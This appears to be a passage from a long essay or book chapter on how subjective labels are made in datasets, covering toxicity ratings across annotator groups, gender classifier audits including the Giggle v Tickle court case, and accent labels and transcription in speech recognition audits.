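The first two rows show that knowing the group barely helps. The last two show that almost all the disagreement would remain if all the annotators came from the same group. Group membership explains (0.05)² / 0.25, or 1%, of the variance.

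The same 10-point gap has a much larger effect on a majority vote, which weakens the case for merging the labels. A majority of five people from group A will call the comment toxic 41% of the time, compared with 59% for five people from group B. With 101 voters, this becomes about 16% and 84%. Adding voters magnifies the panel's leaning, as it did with the dialect insult, so a dataset maker who recruits only from group A will give many such comments a label that group B would reject.

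Group membership can therefore be a poor predictor of one person's judgement and still strongly affect the gold label. This supports recruiting annotators from all the groups concerned, but it gives much less support to treating a few of them as spokespeople for their group, since nearly half of group B disagrees with the rest.

The gap also depends on the comment. In Sap and colleagues' study of beliefs, conservatives found the racist posts less offensive than liberals did, and the swearwords more offensive. In a dataset containing both, these differences would partly cancel out, which may be why Kumar and colleagues found no overall difference between conservatives and liberals.

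Maurer and colleagues found several patterns of this kind. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. Among conservatives in the hate speech data, older people gave lower ratings than younger people, but among liberals they gave higher ratings. One result from D3CODE suggests that women react more strongly than men to slurs about prostitution. These findings are tentative, since only about half of the effects in one half of D3CODE's annotators also appeared in the other half. But they suggest that whether women rate comments as more toxic than men do is too broad a question, and that it would be better to ask which comments men and women rate differently.

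### A study that could settle it

A better study would have to separate several influences on a rating, which we can write as a sum:

rating = average + comment + group + person + (group × comment) + (person × comment) + slip

"Comment" is how much worse people overall find this comment than the average one. "Group" is how strict a group is across all comments, and "person" is how much stricter someone is than the rest of their group. The two terms in brackets are a group's reaction to a particular comment, such as women's reaction to a slur about women, and one person's reaction to a particular comment. "Slip" is whatever would change if the same person answered again.

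Most datasets can't separate sincere disagreement from error, because each annotator rates each comment only once. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in DICES and say it needs more work. The remedy is to have annotators rate the same comments again some weeks later, as Abercrombie and colleagues did. Researchers could then compare, for the same comments, how often people agree with their own earlier ratings, with members of their own group, and with members of other groups.

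In the example above, people agreed with their own group 50.5% of the time and with the other group 49.5% of the time. Suppose they also repeated their own answers 75% of the time. The drop from 75% to 50.5% would reflect stable differences between individuals, and the further drop to 49.5% would reflect differences between the groups. A perspectivist would then have a strong case for modelling individuals but a weak one for modelling these two groups. If people instead repeated their own answers only 52% of the time, there would be hardly any stable opinions to model.

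Researchers would also need to recruit the groups deliberately. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a dataset of comments in three Arabic dialects, labelled for sexism by native speakers. Each dialect has the same three annotators, two men and one woman. This matches annotators to dialects carefully, but if the woman labels more comments as sexist, researchers can't tell whether that reflects her gender or her own opinion.

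Who happens to rate which comments can also mislead. In the hate speech data, Maurer and colleagues found an apparent link between being Hindu and giving low ratings to comments with a lot of slang and misspellings, but those comments happened to have more Hindu annotators. This can't happen when everyone rates every comment, as in the smaller DICES set.

A study needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap like the one above on a single comment. With 25 per group, roughly what DICES has for each racial group, the margin of error on the gap for one conversation is about 28 points either way. Pooling many conversations gives a better estimate of how strict a group is overall, but doesn't help identify which conversations divide the groups.

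Beliefs seem to predict ratings better than demographics do, so the researchers should measure beliefs too, preferably some weeks before the annotators see any comments. Two groups of 390 people who each rated 100 comments twice would produce 156,000 ratings. Kumar and colleagues collected more than three times as many, but spread them over so many comments that each had only five annotators.

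## Do gender labels assigned by others match people's own?

Researchers can only compare annotators' toxicity labels with each other, but they can also check gender labels by asking the people in the photographs. For most people, an outsider's label nearly always matches their own. It matches less often for transgender people, and a program with only two labels can never match a non-binary person's own label.

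### Photographs that people tagged themselves

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, used photographs from Instagram, where many people tag pictures of themselves with their gender. They collected 350 photographs for each of seven gender tags, or 2,450 in all. They kept only clear, unfiltered pictures of a single face, with at least three-quarters of it visible, so that poor images wouldn't explain the classifiers' mistakes. They ran the photographs through gender classifiers from four companies and counted a result as correct if it matched the tag.

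| Classifier | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% | 0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.9% | 0% |
| **Average** | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% | 0% |

The classifiers returned only "male" or "female" (Clarifai's returned "masculine" or "feminine"), so no answer could have been correct for the last three tags, and their scores were bound to be zero.

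The other figures only roughly indicate how the software would treat transgender people in general. People choose which pictures to post, and those who publicly tag themselves #transman may look different from those who don't. Many posts also carried more than one of the tags, and a transgender man may use just #man, so the researchers don't assume that everyone tagged #man or #woman was cisgender.

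The reason the software did so much worse on transgender men than on transgender women isn't clear. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker suspect that the companies had trained it on a narrower range of men than of women. Where each company set the dividing line between "female" and "male" may also be part of the reason. Amazon's classifier leaned towards "female", since it made more mistakes on #man than on #woman, and it had the largest gap between transgender women and transgender men (29 points). Clarifai's leaned towards "male" and had almost no gap. Moving the line would reduce mistakes on one group but increase them on the other.

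Two Microsoft programs also disagreed about a picture of a muscular transgender man with glasses. The gender classifier correctly labelled him male, but a separate image-labelling tool returned both "man" and "woman". Three of the eight companies in the study's wider review that offered gender classifiers provided no confidence score, so a developer might not notice when a label was uncertain.

### Scoring the same results by sex

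Someone who thinks the label should record sex would score these results differently. The tags don't indicate anyone's sex, so rescoring requires assuming that the original birth records listed everyone tagged #transwoman as male and everyone tagged #transman as female, and that nobody tagged #man or #woman was transgender. The scores for #man and #woman then stay the same, but only 413 of the 1,400 results for #transman (29.5%) and 177 of the 1,400 for #transwoman (12.6%) count as correct. The 1,050 photographs with non-binary tags have to be left out, because those tags don't indicate the person's recorded sex.

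The software should have scored about 98% on all four tags by this measure if it was detecting sex, or by the original measure if it was detecting gender identity. It didn't score that well on all four by either measure. The simplest explanation is that it classifies people by appearance, which usually fits both their sex and their identity. Many transgender people change their appearance through clothes, hairstyles, hormones or surgery, and some change it more than others. We'd also expect programs to rely on appearance when they learn from photographs that annotators labelled by looking at them.

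Gender classifiers respond to more than obvious cues such as long hair or a beard. Microsoft's image-labelling tool applied the label "woman" to a transgender man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick, as a stranger might have. But Microsoft's software also misclassified a transgender man with a beard. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker cite research by Muthukumar and colleagues, who found that eyes, cheeks and lips predicted a classifier's answer better than hair length did.

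Neither way of scoring changes a classifier's overall accuracy much. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and 1% of them are transgender, half of them men and half women. The table applies the study's average accuracies, treating the figures for #man and #woman as those for people who aren't transgender.

| | Correct by stated gender | Correct by sex recorded at birth |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 people who aren't transgender | 9,697 | 9,697 |
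| 100 transgender people | 79 | 21 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **97.8%** | **97.2%** |

The two definitions give opposite answers for all 100 transgender people, but the overall scores differ by only 0.6 percentage points. Even a program that was wrong about every transgender person would score 97.0%. A company can therefore report an accuracy of about 97% without deciding what its labels mean.

The mistakes are also unevenly distributed, which the average doesn't show. Scored by stated gender, the program makes 224 mistakes, and about 21 of them, or 9%, concern the 1% of people who are transgender. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten transgender people. If the program got seven of those right, its true accuracy for the group could plausibly be from 40% to 89%. To measure it properly, an auditor has to look for transgender participants, as Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker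 did.

### Where gold labels for gender come from

Most tests of gender classifiers don't ask the people pictured what their gender is. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), the face-classifier audit described earlier, used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and inferred each politician's gender from their name, titles such as "Mr" or "Ms", and the photograph.

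These labels were probably good for that purpose. A politician's name and title are better evidence of gender than a face, and a few wrong labels could not have produced a 34-point gap between dark-skinned women and light-skinned men. But the method allowed only two genders and gave no way to tell who was transgender, so the audit could not have revealed the gaps found with the Instagram photographs.

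In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined the documentation of 92 image databases used in face research. The racial categories varied between databases, but the gender categories were repeatedly "male" and "female". The vast majority of database makers cited no source for their definitions of race and gender, and did not describe how annotators had assigned the labels.

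Because of the poor documentation, a researcher who finds "female" in two databases can't tell whether it refers to sex, gender identity or the look of a face in either of them, though the labels may still be correct. The racial categories differ visibly between databases, so researchers can see that they shouldn't merge them, but the gender categories look the same even if the makers meant different things.

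Adding a third gender option does little if annotators rarely choose it. FACET, a test set of 31,702 images from Meta, includes a non-binary category in its labels for perceived gender. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports that FACET's images fall into nine combinations of gender and age group, the largest with 22,008 images and the smallest with 3. The smallest groups are presumably the non-binary ones, and three images are too few to measure a classifier's accuracy reliably.

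AI models use the "nonbinary" option just as rarely. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) gave a model the choice of "female", "male", "nonbinary" and "unclear" for 5,675,715 figures of people in AI-generated pictures. The model chose "nonbinary" for 332 of them, or about one in 17,000. These figures have no gender of their own, so the result only shows how the model assigns labels. The study also checked a sample of the images in which the model could recognise no gender, to see whether they included non-binary people, and mostly found people who were blurred, distant or partly covered.

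We can't tell from such counts how many non-binary people appear in photographs. Non-binary people don't share a look, and an annotator who sees someone with a beard will usually choose "male" however that person identifies. We should therefore expect strangers to assign non-binary labels rarely.

### What newer models match

Girrbach and colleagues report that modern models that handle both pictures and text agree almost perfectly with people's ratings of perceived gender when there are two options. Agreement fell noticeably only for pictures less than 30 pixels on one side. They also found that their own classifier sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

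To compare models with people's own answers rather than onlookers' labels, Xiang and colleagues built FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants consented to the use of their pictures and described themselves. The researchers asked for pronouns instead of gender because people usually share their pronouns more openly and may consider their sex or gender identity private.

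Xiang and colleagues tested two models, including CLIP, the image-and-text model that Girrbach and colleagues also tested. CLIP had to choose among descriptions, some of which mentioned a gender and some of which left it unspecified. It gave an unspecified label with a probability of 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she". It seems to have treated men as the default, whose gender didn't need to be mentioned. CLIP also often misgendered people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype, such as men with long hair.

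The other model, BLIP-2, answers questions about images. It got pronouns wrong about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". It also mentioned gender unprompted. When the researchers asked why a person was likeable, it often gave answers like "because she is a woman".

CLIP and BLIP-2 are several years old, and current models may well make fewer of these mistakes. Pronouns also don't indicate whether someone is transgender, so the audit can't show whether the gaps in the Instagram study have narrowed. But it shows that departing from a stereotype can lead a model to mislabel people who aren't transgender.

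Asking people their gender is also expensive. Xiang and colleagues spent nearly $308,500 collecting 28,703 images, of which they kept about a third, and around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Downloading photographs and having strangers guess the gender costs far less, which probably explains why so many researchers have done it.

### Two definitions of the correct answer

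Whether a gender label is mistaken depends on what the right label is, and people hold two incompatible views of that. The identity-based view is that whether someone is a woman, a man or neither depends on their own sense of who they are. On this view, the records made at birth were predictions that turned out wrong for some people, and anyone who wants to know someone's gender should ask. "Female" would be the wrong label for a man who has lived as a man for twenty years, and it would mislead anyone who relied on it, such as a shop assistant who was looking for a "female" customer and would overlook him.

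On the sex-based view, "woman" and "man" are the ordinary words for female and male adults, and a person's sense of identity doesn't change which one they are. Sex is a fact about the body that matters in medicine, sport and places where people undress. Researchers also need to know it to find out whether women are treated worse because they are female. Supporters of this view can accept that some people feel deep distress about their sex or live as the other one, but they don't think this changes the fact to be recorded.

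Their case is strongest for statistics in which one sex is rare. Suppose 9,800 males and 200 females commit some offence, and 1% of the males are recorded as women. The records then show 298 women, of whom 98, or about a third, are male. Conclusions about female offenders drawn from these records would be unreliable, even though almost every label is the same under both definitions.

About two-thirds of US adults in the Pew survey described earlier leaned towards this view. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court held, in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers*, that "sex" and "woman" in Britain's Equality Act refer to biological sex. The ruling concerns only the wording of that Act, and legislators can give the same words another meaning elsewhere.

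A dataset maker can avoid part of the dispute by recording sex and gender identity in separate fields. Researchers could then use whichever they needed, which would resolve the example above. People would still argue about which field should use the words "woman" and "man". A question about sex at birth also forces transgender people to either reveal that they are transgender or leave the question blank.

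A recent Australian case shows how that can matter. Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026) describes a health worker in New South Wales who applied for an internal transfer. The employer's standard checks required the worker to disclose typically female former names to someone who would sit on the interview panel. In September 2026 a tribunal found indirect discrimination and awarded the worker $35,000. The post argues that the tribunal got the law wrong.

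Face classifiers don't help much in recording either sex or gender identity. Anyone who wants to record these has to ask people or consult documents. Labels assigned from photographs record perceived gender, and dataset makers ought to call them that.

### Giggle v Tickle

The dispute over definitions reached the Australian courts after a transgender woman, Roxanne Tickle, signed up for Giggle, the women-only app mentioned earlier. Its founder, Sall Grover, marketed the social network as a safe online space. Tickle uploaded a selfie when she joined in February 2021, and software that distinguished men's faces from women's accepted it. According to the judgment by Perry, Abraham and Kennett (2026) in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, Giggle had deliberately set the software below its maximum reliability because it preferred mistakenly admitting men to mistakenly excluding women.

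A member of staff could later look at the photographs and overrule the software, and a substantial number of users lost access this way. Tickle lost hers in September or early October 2021. The reviewer was probably Grover, who couldn't remember the decision but said she went through large numbers of selfies quickly. By then, Tickle had at least five possible labels:

| Source | Label |
|---|---|
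| Tickle herself | Woman |
| Sex recorded at birth | Male |
| Updated Queensland birth certificate, issued after surgery | Female |
| Giggle's software | Female |
| Giggle's human reviewer | Male |

The last two came from the same photograph. At the time, Giggle excluded everyone who was male at birth, so by its own standard the software had made a mistake and the reviewer had corrected it. But neither a person nor a program can reliably tell sex at birth from a face. If Giggle's software had worked like the four classifiers in the Instagram study, it would have admitted about 87% of transgender women and turned away about 70% of transgender men. Giggle wanted the opposite, since Grover testified that the app was open to transgender men.

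Tickle sued under Australia's Sex Discrimination Act. In August 2024 a Federal Court judge found indirect discrimination, which means imposing a condition that disadvantages a protected group, and awarded her $10,000. The judge rejected her claim of direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Tickle had not proved that Grover knew she was transgender. Grover had most likely glanced at the selfie and thought Tickle looked male.

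On May 15, 2026, the Full Court, a panel of three judges hearing the appeal, went further. It found two instances of direct discrimination, one for removing Tickle and one for refusing to let her back in, and raised the award to $20,000. Its reasoning depended on the wording of the Act:

- **Appearance counts.** The Act defines gender identity to include a person's gender-related appearance and mannerisms as well as their identity. Giggle had excluded Tickle because of how her face looked, and the court held that this was enough. She didn't have to prove that Grover knew she was transgender.
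- **The comparison is with other women.** Direct discrimination requires worse treatment than somebody with a different gender identity would have received. The court compared Tickle with a woman who isn't transgender, whom Giggle would have admitted.
- **Promoting women's equality was no defence to this claim.** The Act permits "special measures" to achieve equality between men and women. The court held that such a measure is protected from claims of sex discrimination but not from claims of gender identity discrimination.

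The court did not decide what "sex" means in the Act, because it could resolve the appeal without doing so. It also did not rule that every women-only service must admit transgender women. The Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026) stresses that nobody had argued that any of the Act's general exemptions applied, such as those for services that can be provided only to one sex and for some sports. Giggle had also tried to argue that its condition was reasonable, but raised this too late.

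Grover's case starts from the belief that sex at birth is the only valid basis for calling someone a woman, and the trial judge accepted that this belief was genuine and not malicious. Giggle removed people who looked male, whatever their gender identity, so Grover argued that it hadn't treated Tickle worse because of her gender identity. In Grover's view, the right comparison was with a man who isn't transgender, and Giggle would have removed him too. Grover also argued that Parliament had listed sex and gender identity separately, and that the court was erasing the difference by treating a judgement about someone's apparent sex as a judgement about their gender identity.

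Grover's argument about special measures had some support in the text. The Act provides that a person taking such a measure does not discriminate under any of a list of sections, including the one on gender identity. The court accepted that this was a possible literal reading but rejected it, partly because it would let someone set up a women-only swimming class to promote equality and then lawfully exclude lesbians. A supporter of Grover could reply that excluding males is necessary to make a class women-only, while excluding lesbians is not. But that reply assumes that transgender women are male in the relevant sense, which is the question the court left open.

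Grover applied to the High Court, Australia's highest court, saying she wanted to protect "single-sex spaces and services based on biological sex, not gender identity", as IBTimes UK's *Female-Only App Founder Launches New Court Fight After Trans Inclusion Ruling* reports. On September 10, 2026, the court refused to hear the appeal, saying it saw "no reason to doubt" the Full Court's reading of the section on special measures.

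A refusal of this kind sets no precedent, according to Law and Religion Australia. The Full Court's decision still binds single judges of the Federal Court and lower federal courts, and state courts may find it persuasive. The blog's author believes the Full Court misread the Act and thinks the quickest way to change the law is for Parliament to amend it, though the High Court could still take a future case about the meaning of "sex".

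## Is an accent a property of the speaker or of the listener?

An accent may depend on who is listening, whereas a person's gender, on either of the definitions above, doesn't depend on who is looking. Someone from Glasgow can have a strong accent to a Texan and hardly any to a neighbour, although both hear the same vowels. If accent lies entirely in the sound, an expert or a program could label a recording once for everybody, but if it also depends on the listener, a dataset's creators have to record who the listeners were.

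The evidence suggests that an accent is partly a property of the speaker and partly of the listener. Pronunciation belongs to the speaker, and software can find regular differences in it between groups of speakers. But how strong or foreign an accent seems, and how well somebody understands it, also depend on the listener. Speech researchers have mostly recorded information only about the speaker.

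### How speech researchers treat accent

Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, examined 22 speech technology papers from 2022 that discussed accent or dialect. None of the papers defined either word. Ten divided speakers by nationality or region, eight by whether they were native speakers, four by first language and two by race, with some papers using more than one method. The two that mentioned race did so only for Black speakers. Two papers gave no categories.

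Different methods of labelling accents can put the same person in different groups. A woman who grew up in Delhi speaking Hindi and English could be labelled "Indian" in one paper, "native" in another and "Hindi" in a third, although she pronounces words the same way each time.

Twenty of the papers treated one accent as the standard, but only three named it. In one of the others, the researchers blamed a word error rate of 64% partly on their participants' accents, without saying which accent the software handled well. Six papers described some speakers as having no accent.

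Listeners got even less attention. Thirteen papers never mentioned a listener, although somebody usually has to transcribe recordings before a program can learn from them. Only one paper described the accent of anyone who labelled speech. Its thirteen annotators, apparently native speakers of American English, rated other people's speech from "no accent" to "very strong accent".

Markl and Lai reviewed 94 papers on "accented" speech and found somewhat better reporting in the 15 that used accent ratings. Fourteen of these reported that the raters were native speakers and how many were men and women. Some also described which other accents the raters knew. This matters because familiarity with an accent affects the rating, as does the order in which people hear the clips.

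A strong accent isn't necessarily hard to understand. Markl and Lai suggest that researchers who care about understanding could ask listeners to write down or repeat what they heard. Confusing a strong accent with one that is hard to understand can affect someone's job. One of the rating studies was meant to help employers detect the "heaviness" of Indian accents so that they could assign or retrain call-centre staff. The raters may have judged an accent heavy even though customers would have understood it easily.

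Researchers can also choose listeners to match the speakers. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested AI-generated voices by having people judge only voices that shared their accent label. This keeps a Texan from rating a Nigerian voice, but the labels were broad. Under "African", one of the two companies offered Kenyan, Nigerian and Tanzanian voices, and the other offered only Nigerian ones. A listener from Lagos could therefore have judged a Tanzanian voice as an example of their own accent.

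### What listeners expect to hear

The best-known evidence that accent depends on the listener comes from experiments that kept the recording the same and changed the listeners' expectations. In *Nonlanguage Factors Affecting Undergraduates' Judgments of Nonnative English-Speaking Teaching Assistants*, Rubin (1992) played American students a lecture by a native speaker of American English. Some students saw a photograph of a white woman as the supposed lecturer, and others saw an Asian woman. Those who saw the Asian woman reported more of a foreign accent and did worse on a comprehension test.

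*The Effect of Social Information on the Perception of Sociolinguistic Variables* (Niedzielski, 1999) varied what listeners were told about a speaker's origin. People from the Detroit area listened to a speaker from Detroit and picked the computer-generated vowel that best matched what they heard. Some had an answer sheet that said the speaker was Canadian, and others had one that said Michigan. Many Detroiters consider a certain pronunciation of the vowel in "house" Canadian, although they often use it themselves. Listeners with the "Canadian" sheet were more likely to choose that vowel.

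Later experiments of this kind have had mixed results. *From Fush to Feesh* (Hay, Nolan and Drager, 2006) found a similar shift among New Zealanders whose answer sheets said either "Australian" or "New Zealander", even though nearly all of them knew they were hearing a New Zealander. *Limited Evidence for Social Priming in the Perception of the BATH and STRUT Vowels* (Lawrence, 2015) tested two vowels that differ between northern and southern England and found little effect. The size of the effect may depend on the vowel, the listeners and how seriously they take the label.

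Researchers also disagree about what Rubin's result means. The students may have been prejudiced and listened less carefully, or any listener may struggle when a voice doesn't fit what they expected. *Social Expectation Improves Speech Perception in Noise* (McGowan, 2015) supports the second explanation. Listeners transcribed Chinese-accented English more accurately when shown a Chinese face than a white one. If prejudice against Asian speakers were the only cause, the Chinese face should have made them do worse.

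Seeing a speaker's face could change what people hear or only what they report. Zheng and Samuel (2017), in *Does Seeing an Asian Face Make Speech Sound More Accented?*, reproduced the effect on accent ratings with still photographs, but it largely disappeared with dubbed videos. They also tested for a change in hearing itself and found none. They conclude that faces affect how people interpret accented speech but not how they perceive it.

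This distinction makes little practical difference to someone collecting accent ratings for a dataset. The label is whatever the annotator reports, so if seeing the speaker's face changes the report, it changes the label, even if the annotator heard the same accent. Dataset makers can prevent this by giving annotators only the audio, as Meta did when it had annotators label vocal pitch. Niedzielski's experiment suggests that they should also hide the speaker's stated nationality.

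None of these experiments shows that accents are imaginary. The Detroit speaker did use the vowel that listeners associated with Canada, and only their reports of it changed.

### When the transcript is the doubtful label

Transcripts also depend on the listener. They seem more objective than accent ratings, because the speaker did say particular words, but a listener has to recognise those words and may be bad at it. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) played recorded sentences in African American English (AAE) to Philadelphia court reporters, who produce the official record of what people say in court. The reporters' transcripts fell well below the accuracy required for certification. The reporters also often failed to paraphrase the sentences correctly, and some of their errors changed who had done what, or when.

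The reporters heard isolated sentences, so they may do better in a real trial, where they know what the case is about. AAE also has its own grammar, so accent wasn't the only difficulty. For example, "I be at my office at 7.30" describes a habit. A transcriber who doesn't know this use of "be" might write "I'll be at my office at 7.30", which describes a plan, and that difference could matter a great deal in a trial.

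Hiring a transcriber who knows AAE would help, but AAE varies by region, age and gender, as Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues point out in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*. A transcriber from Philadelphia may miss things that a younger speaker from Atlanta says.

Errors in human transcripts can distort an audit of automatic speech recognition. Suppose someone says 1,000 words and the transcriber gets 50 of them wrong. A program that recognises every word correctly will be given an error rate of 5%, because it differs from the transcript on 50 words, while one that makes the same 50 mistakes as the transcriber will be given 0%. Bad transcripts can make a gap between accents look larger than it is, or hide one if the program was trained on transcripts with the same mistakes.

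Prinos and colleagues think this problem undermines the common explanation that ASR performs worse on some accents because developers have too few recordings of them. If transcribers keep making mistakes on an accent, more recordings will bring more wrong transcripts. They didn't measure how much of any performance gap comes from these mistakes, but their remedy is easy enough to try anyway. A project like Common Voice could ask volunteers which accents they understand well and send them matching clips.

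The same worry applies to medical labels, because an expert who doesn't know an accent could mistake one of its ordinary features for a symptom. Three of the 22 papers described software for assessing speech or health disorders, including speech problems after cancer surgery. None of the three gave the accents of the experts whose diagnoses the software was supposed to match.

Auditors can avoid most of the problem by having everyone read the same text, because they then know the words in advance. They still have to correct for people who misread it. ASR makes fewer errors on read speech than on conversation, so such audits probably understate the errors people encounter in daily life.

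### What classifiers recover

Programs can predict a speaker's accent label from the sound fairly well, which they couldn't do if accents existed only in listeners' minds. In *CommonAccent*, Zuluaga-Gomez, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on Common Voice recordings, using accent labels supplied by the speakers. The best one chose the right label out of 16 English accents for 97.1% of test clips. Its internal representations placed England near Wales and Scotland, the United States near Canada, and Australia near New Zealand, although the training labels contained no information about which countries were neighbours or had a shared history.

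The 97.1% probably overstates how well the classifier recognises accents. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues pooled the labelled clips and re-split them into training and test sets, and they don't mention keeping each speaker's clips in the same set. If clips from one person end up in both sets, a classifier can do well by matching the voice or the microphone. Their Italian results also look odd, because the classifier scored 76.1% on one held-out set and 99.0% on another of the same size.

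*Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later tested the weaker of the two kinds of CommonAccent classifier on other recordings. It had scored up to 89.7% on its own test, but scored only 66.3% on one new dataset and 69.4% on another. Some of the drop may come from converting its labels to the scheme used in *Vox-Profile*. Even so, 66% is much higher than a program could score if the labels were unrelated to the sound.

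*Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence. The researchers, at Google, trained an accent classifier without any Indian-accented examples, but its internal representations of new Indian-accented clips still formed a separate group when plotted. They used this grouping to find Indian-accented speech in a huge collection of YouTube audio and trained a speech recogniser on it. The recogniser's error rate on Indian accents was 14.4%, compared with 15.2% after training on a random sample of the audio. The rate fell to 13.7% when they instead found the speech with a classifier trained on labelled Indian examples. Since the labels improved speech recognition, the annotators had not merely imagined the accent.

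Kim and colleagues also noticed some clips with a "US" label among the Indian ones. They listened to a sample and judged every clip in it closer to an Indian accent. They say that the labels reflect where speakers live, and call them noisy. That may be right, but somebody who moved from Mumbai to Chicago twenty years ago might sincerely call their own accent American. The classifier's output matched the researchers' judgement of what the clips resembled, which is useful to an engineer. But the researchers can't determine by listening whether the speakers labelled themselves wrongly.

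Accent classifiers also need a lot of training speech. Kim and colleagues' first attempt averaged 32% across eight accents and got none of the Irish or Scottish clips right, probably because the training data had fewer than 100 speakers of each. Starting from a model already trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of YouTube speech raised the average to about 73%. They suspected that some of their good results were partly due to the classifier relying on individual voices or background noise.

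### Eleven datasets and sixteen labels

Regular differences in sound don't determine where one accent stops and the next begins. Feng and colleagues had to decide this when they built Vox-Profile, which combines 11 datasets of English speech. Common Voice supplied speakers' own accent labels. Several other datasets recorded the speaker's first language, and others recorded a region. They converted all of these into 16 labels and sorted those into three broad groups.

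| Broad group | Narrow labels |
|---|---|
| North America | North America |
| British Isles | English, Scottish, Welsh, Northern Irish, Irish |
| Other regions and languages | Oceania, South Africa, East Asia, Southeast Asia, South Asia, Germanic, Romance, Slavic, Semitic, Other |

Some accent labels describe where people come from, and others describe the family of their first language. Feng and colleagues argue for language families because related languages tend to affect a person's English in similar ways, and these effects don't follow national borders. A label based on how people are likely to sound is more useful for training a classifier than one based on their nationality.

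The merger still hides many differences between accents. One of the datasets covers eight dialect regions of the United States, which all became "North America". "Romance" covers native speakers of French, Spanish and Italian. "Other" includes both Finns and Nigerians, whose English has no special resemblance, because there were too few recordings to give either group its own label. Feng and colleagues also discarded clips labelled "British" because the label doesn't identify a region. That makes sense for their purpose, but it removes people who think "British" correctly describes how they speak.

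The merged label also doesn't show what it was based on. One clip may be labelled "South Asia" because the speaker chose an Indian accent from a menu, and another because the speaker's first language was Hindi. Someone who grew up in London speaking Hindi at home could be labelled "English" or "South Asia", depending on whether the original dataset recorded the speaker's choice of accent or first language.

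A classifier scores higher when its labels are broader. Feng and colleagues' best model got 75.8% of clips right with the 16 labels and 92.8% with the three broad groups. Mistaking a Welsh accent for a Scottish one lowers only the first score, because both accents belong to the same broad group.

Feng and colleagues also checked whether predicted labels could replace recorded ones in an audit. They ran a speech recogniser on a dataset with known accents and compared its error rates across the three broad groups. With either kind of label, North American speakers had the lowest error rate. This is encouraging for auditors whose recordings have no accent labels. However, the check used only clips for which the classifier was fairly confident, which probably leaves out people with mixed or unusual accents, and a speech recogniser may do particularly badly on them.

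### What a broad group hides in an audit

An auditor who reports one error rate for "British" speech can miss large differences within it. Markl (2022), in *Language variation and algorithmic bias*, tested Amazon's and Google's speech recognisers on 102 teenagers from nine cities in Britain and Ireland, all reading the same version of *Cinderella*. Markl estimated these word error rates for Amazon, after adjusting for gender and how fast people spoke:

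| City | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Cambridge | 11.2% |
| Dublin | 12.4% |
| Leeds | 12.6% |
| Cardiff | 15.7% |
| London | 16.0% |
| Newcastle | 16.5% |
| Liverpool | 17.2% |
| Bradford | 20.1% |
| Belfast | 20.2% |
| **Average of the nine** | **15.8%** |

An audit that used Vox-Profile's broad group "British Isles" would report only the last line. It would not show that Amazon's program made nearly twice as many errors for speakers from Belfast as for speakers from Cambridge.

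The broad figure also depends on who is in the sample. If Cambridge speakers read 1,000 words and Belfast speakers read another 1,000, the program makes about 112 + 202 = 314 errors in 2,000 words, or 15.7%. If Cambridge speakers read 1,800 of the words and Belfast speakers read 200, the program makes about 202 + 40 = 242 errors, or 12.1%. A company could therefore report an improvement of more than three percentage points by recruiting more people from Cambridge, without changing the program.

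Narrower labels help only if they separate speakers whose results differ. Vox-Profile separates "Irish" from "Northern Irish", which would reveal the gap between Dublin and Belfast. But its label "English" covers six of Markl's cities, which average 15.6% and include Cambridge and Bradford. The Bradford speakers were bilingual in Punjabi and English, so the auditor might learn more by asking which languages people speak than by using narrower regional labels. Each estimate is also rough, because there were only about 11 speakers per city.

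Markl's analysis of the errors shows that the speaker and the listener, here a transcription program, both contribute. Several Belfast speakers pronounced "hair" much like "her" in the prestige accent of southern England, and the programs wrote "her". That vowel is measurable in the recording, but it causes an error only because the program matches it to the wrong word, which people from Belfast would not do. Markl infers that the companies had trained their programs mostly on southern speech.

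The two programs also did badly on different speakers. One recording of a woman from Belfast had an error rate of 9% with Amazon's program and 60% with Google's, which left out many of the words. Google's program did best on the London speakers, who were of Caribbean descent, so its results don't fit a simple ranking from prestigious to stigmatised accents. If an auditor called Belfast English "difficult" because of Google's result, the label would describe Google's program as much as the accent.

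### Audits by birth country and over time

Auditors can avoid arguments about accent labels by noting a plain fact, such as where a speaker was born. DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition*, using recordings of 2,713 people from 171 countries. Everyone read the same paragraph, which begins "Please call Stella" and which linguists wrote to include most of the sounds of English. The researchers ran the recordings through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's speech recognisers in 2021.

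They measured word information lost, which runs from 0 (a perfect transcript) to 1:

word information lost = 1 − H² / ((H + S + D)(H + S + I))

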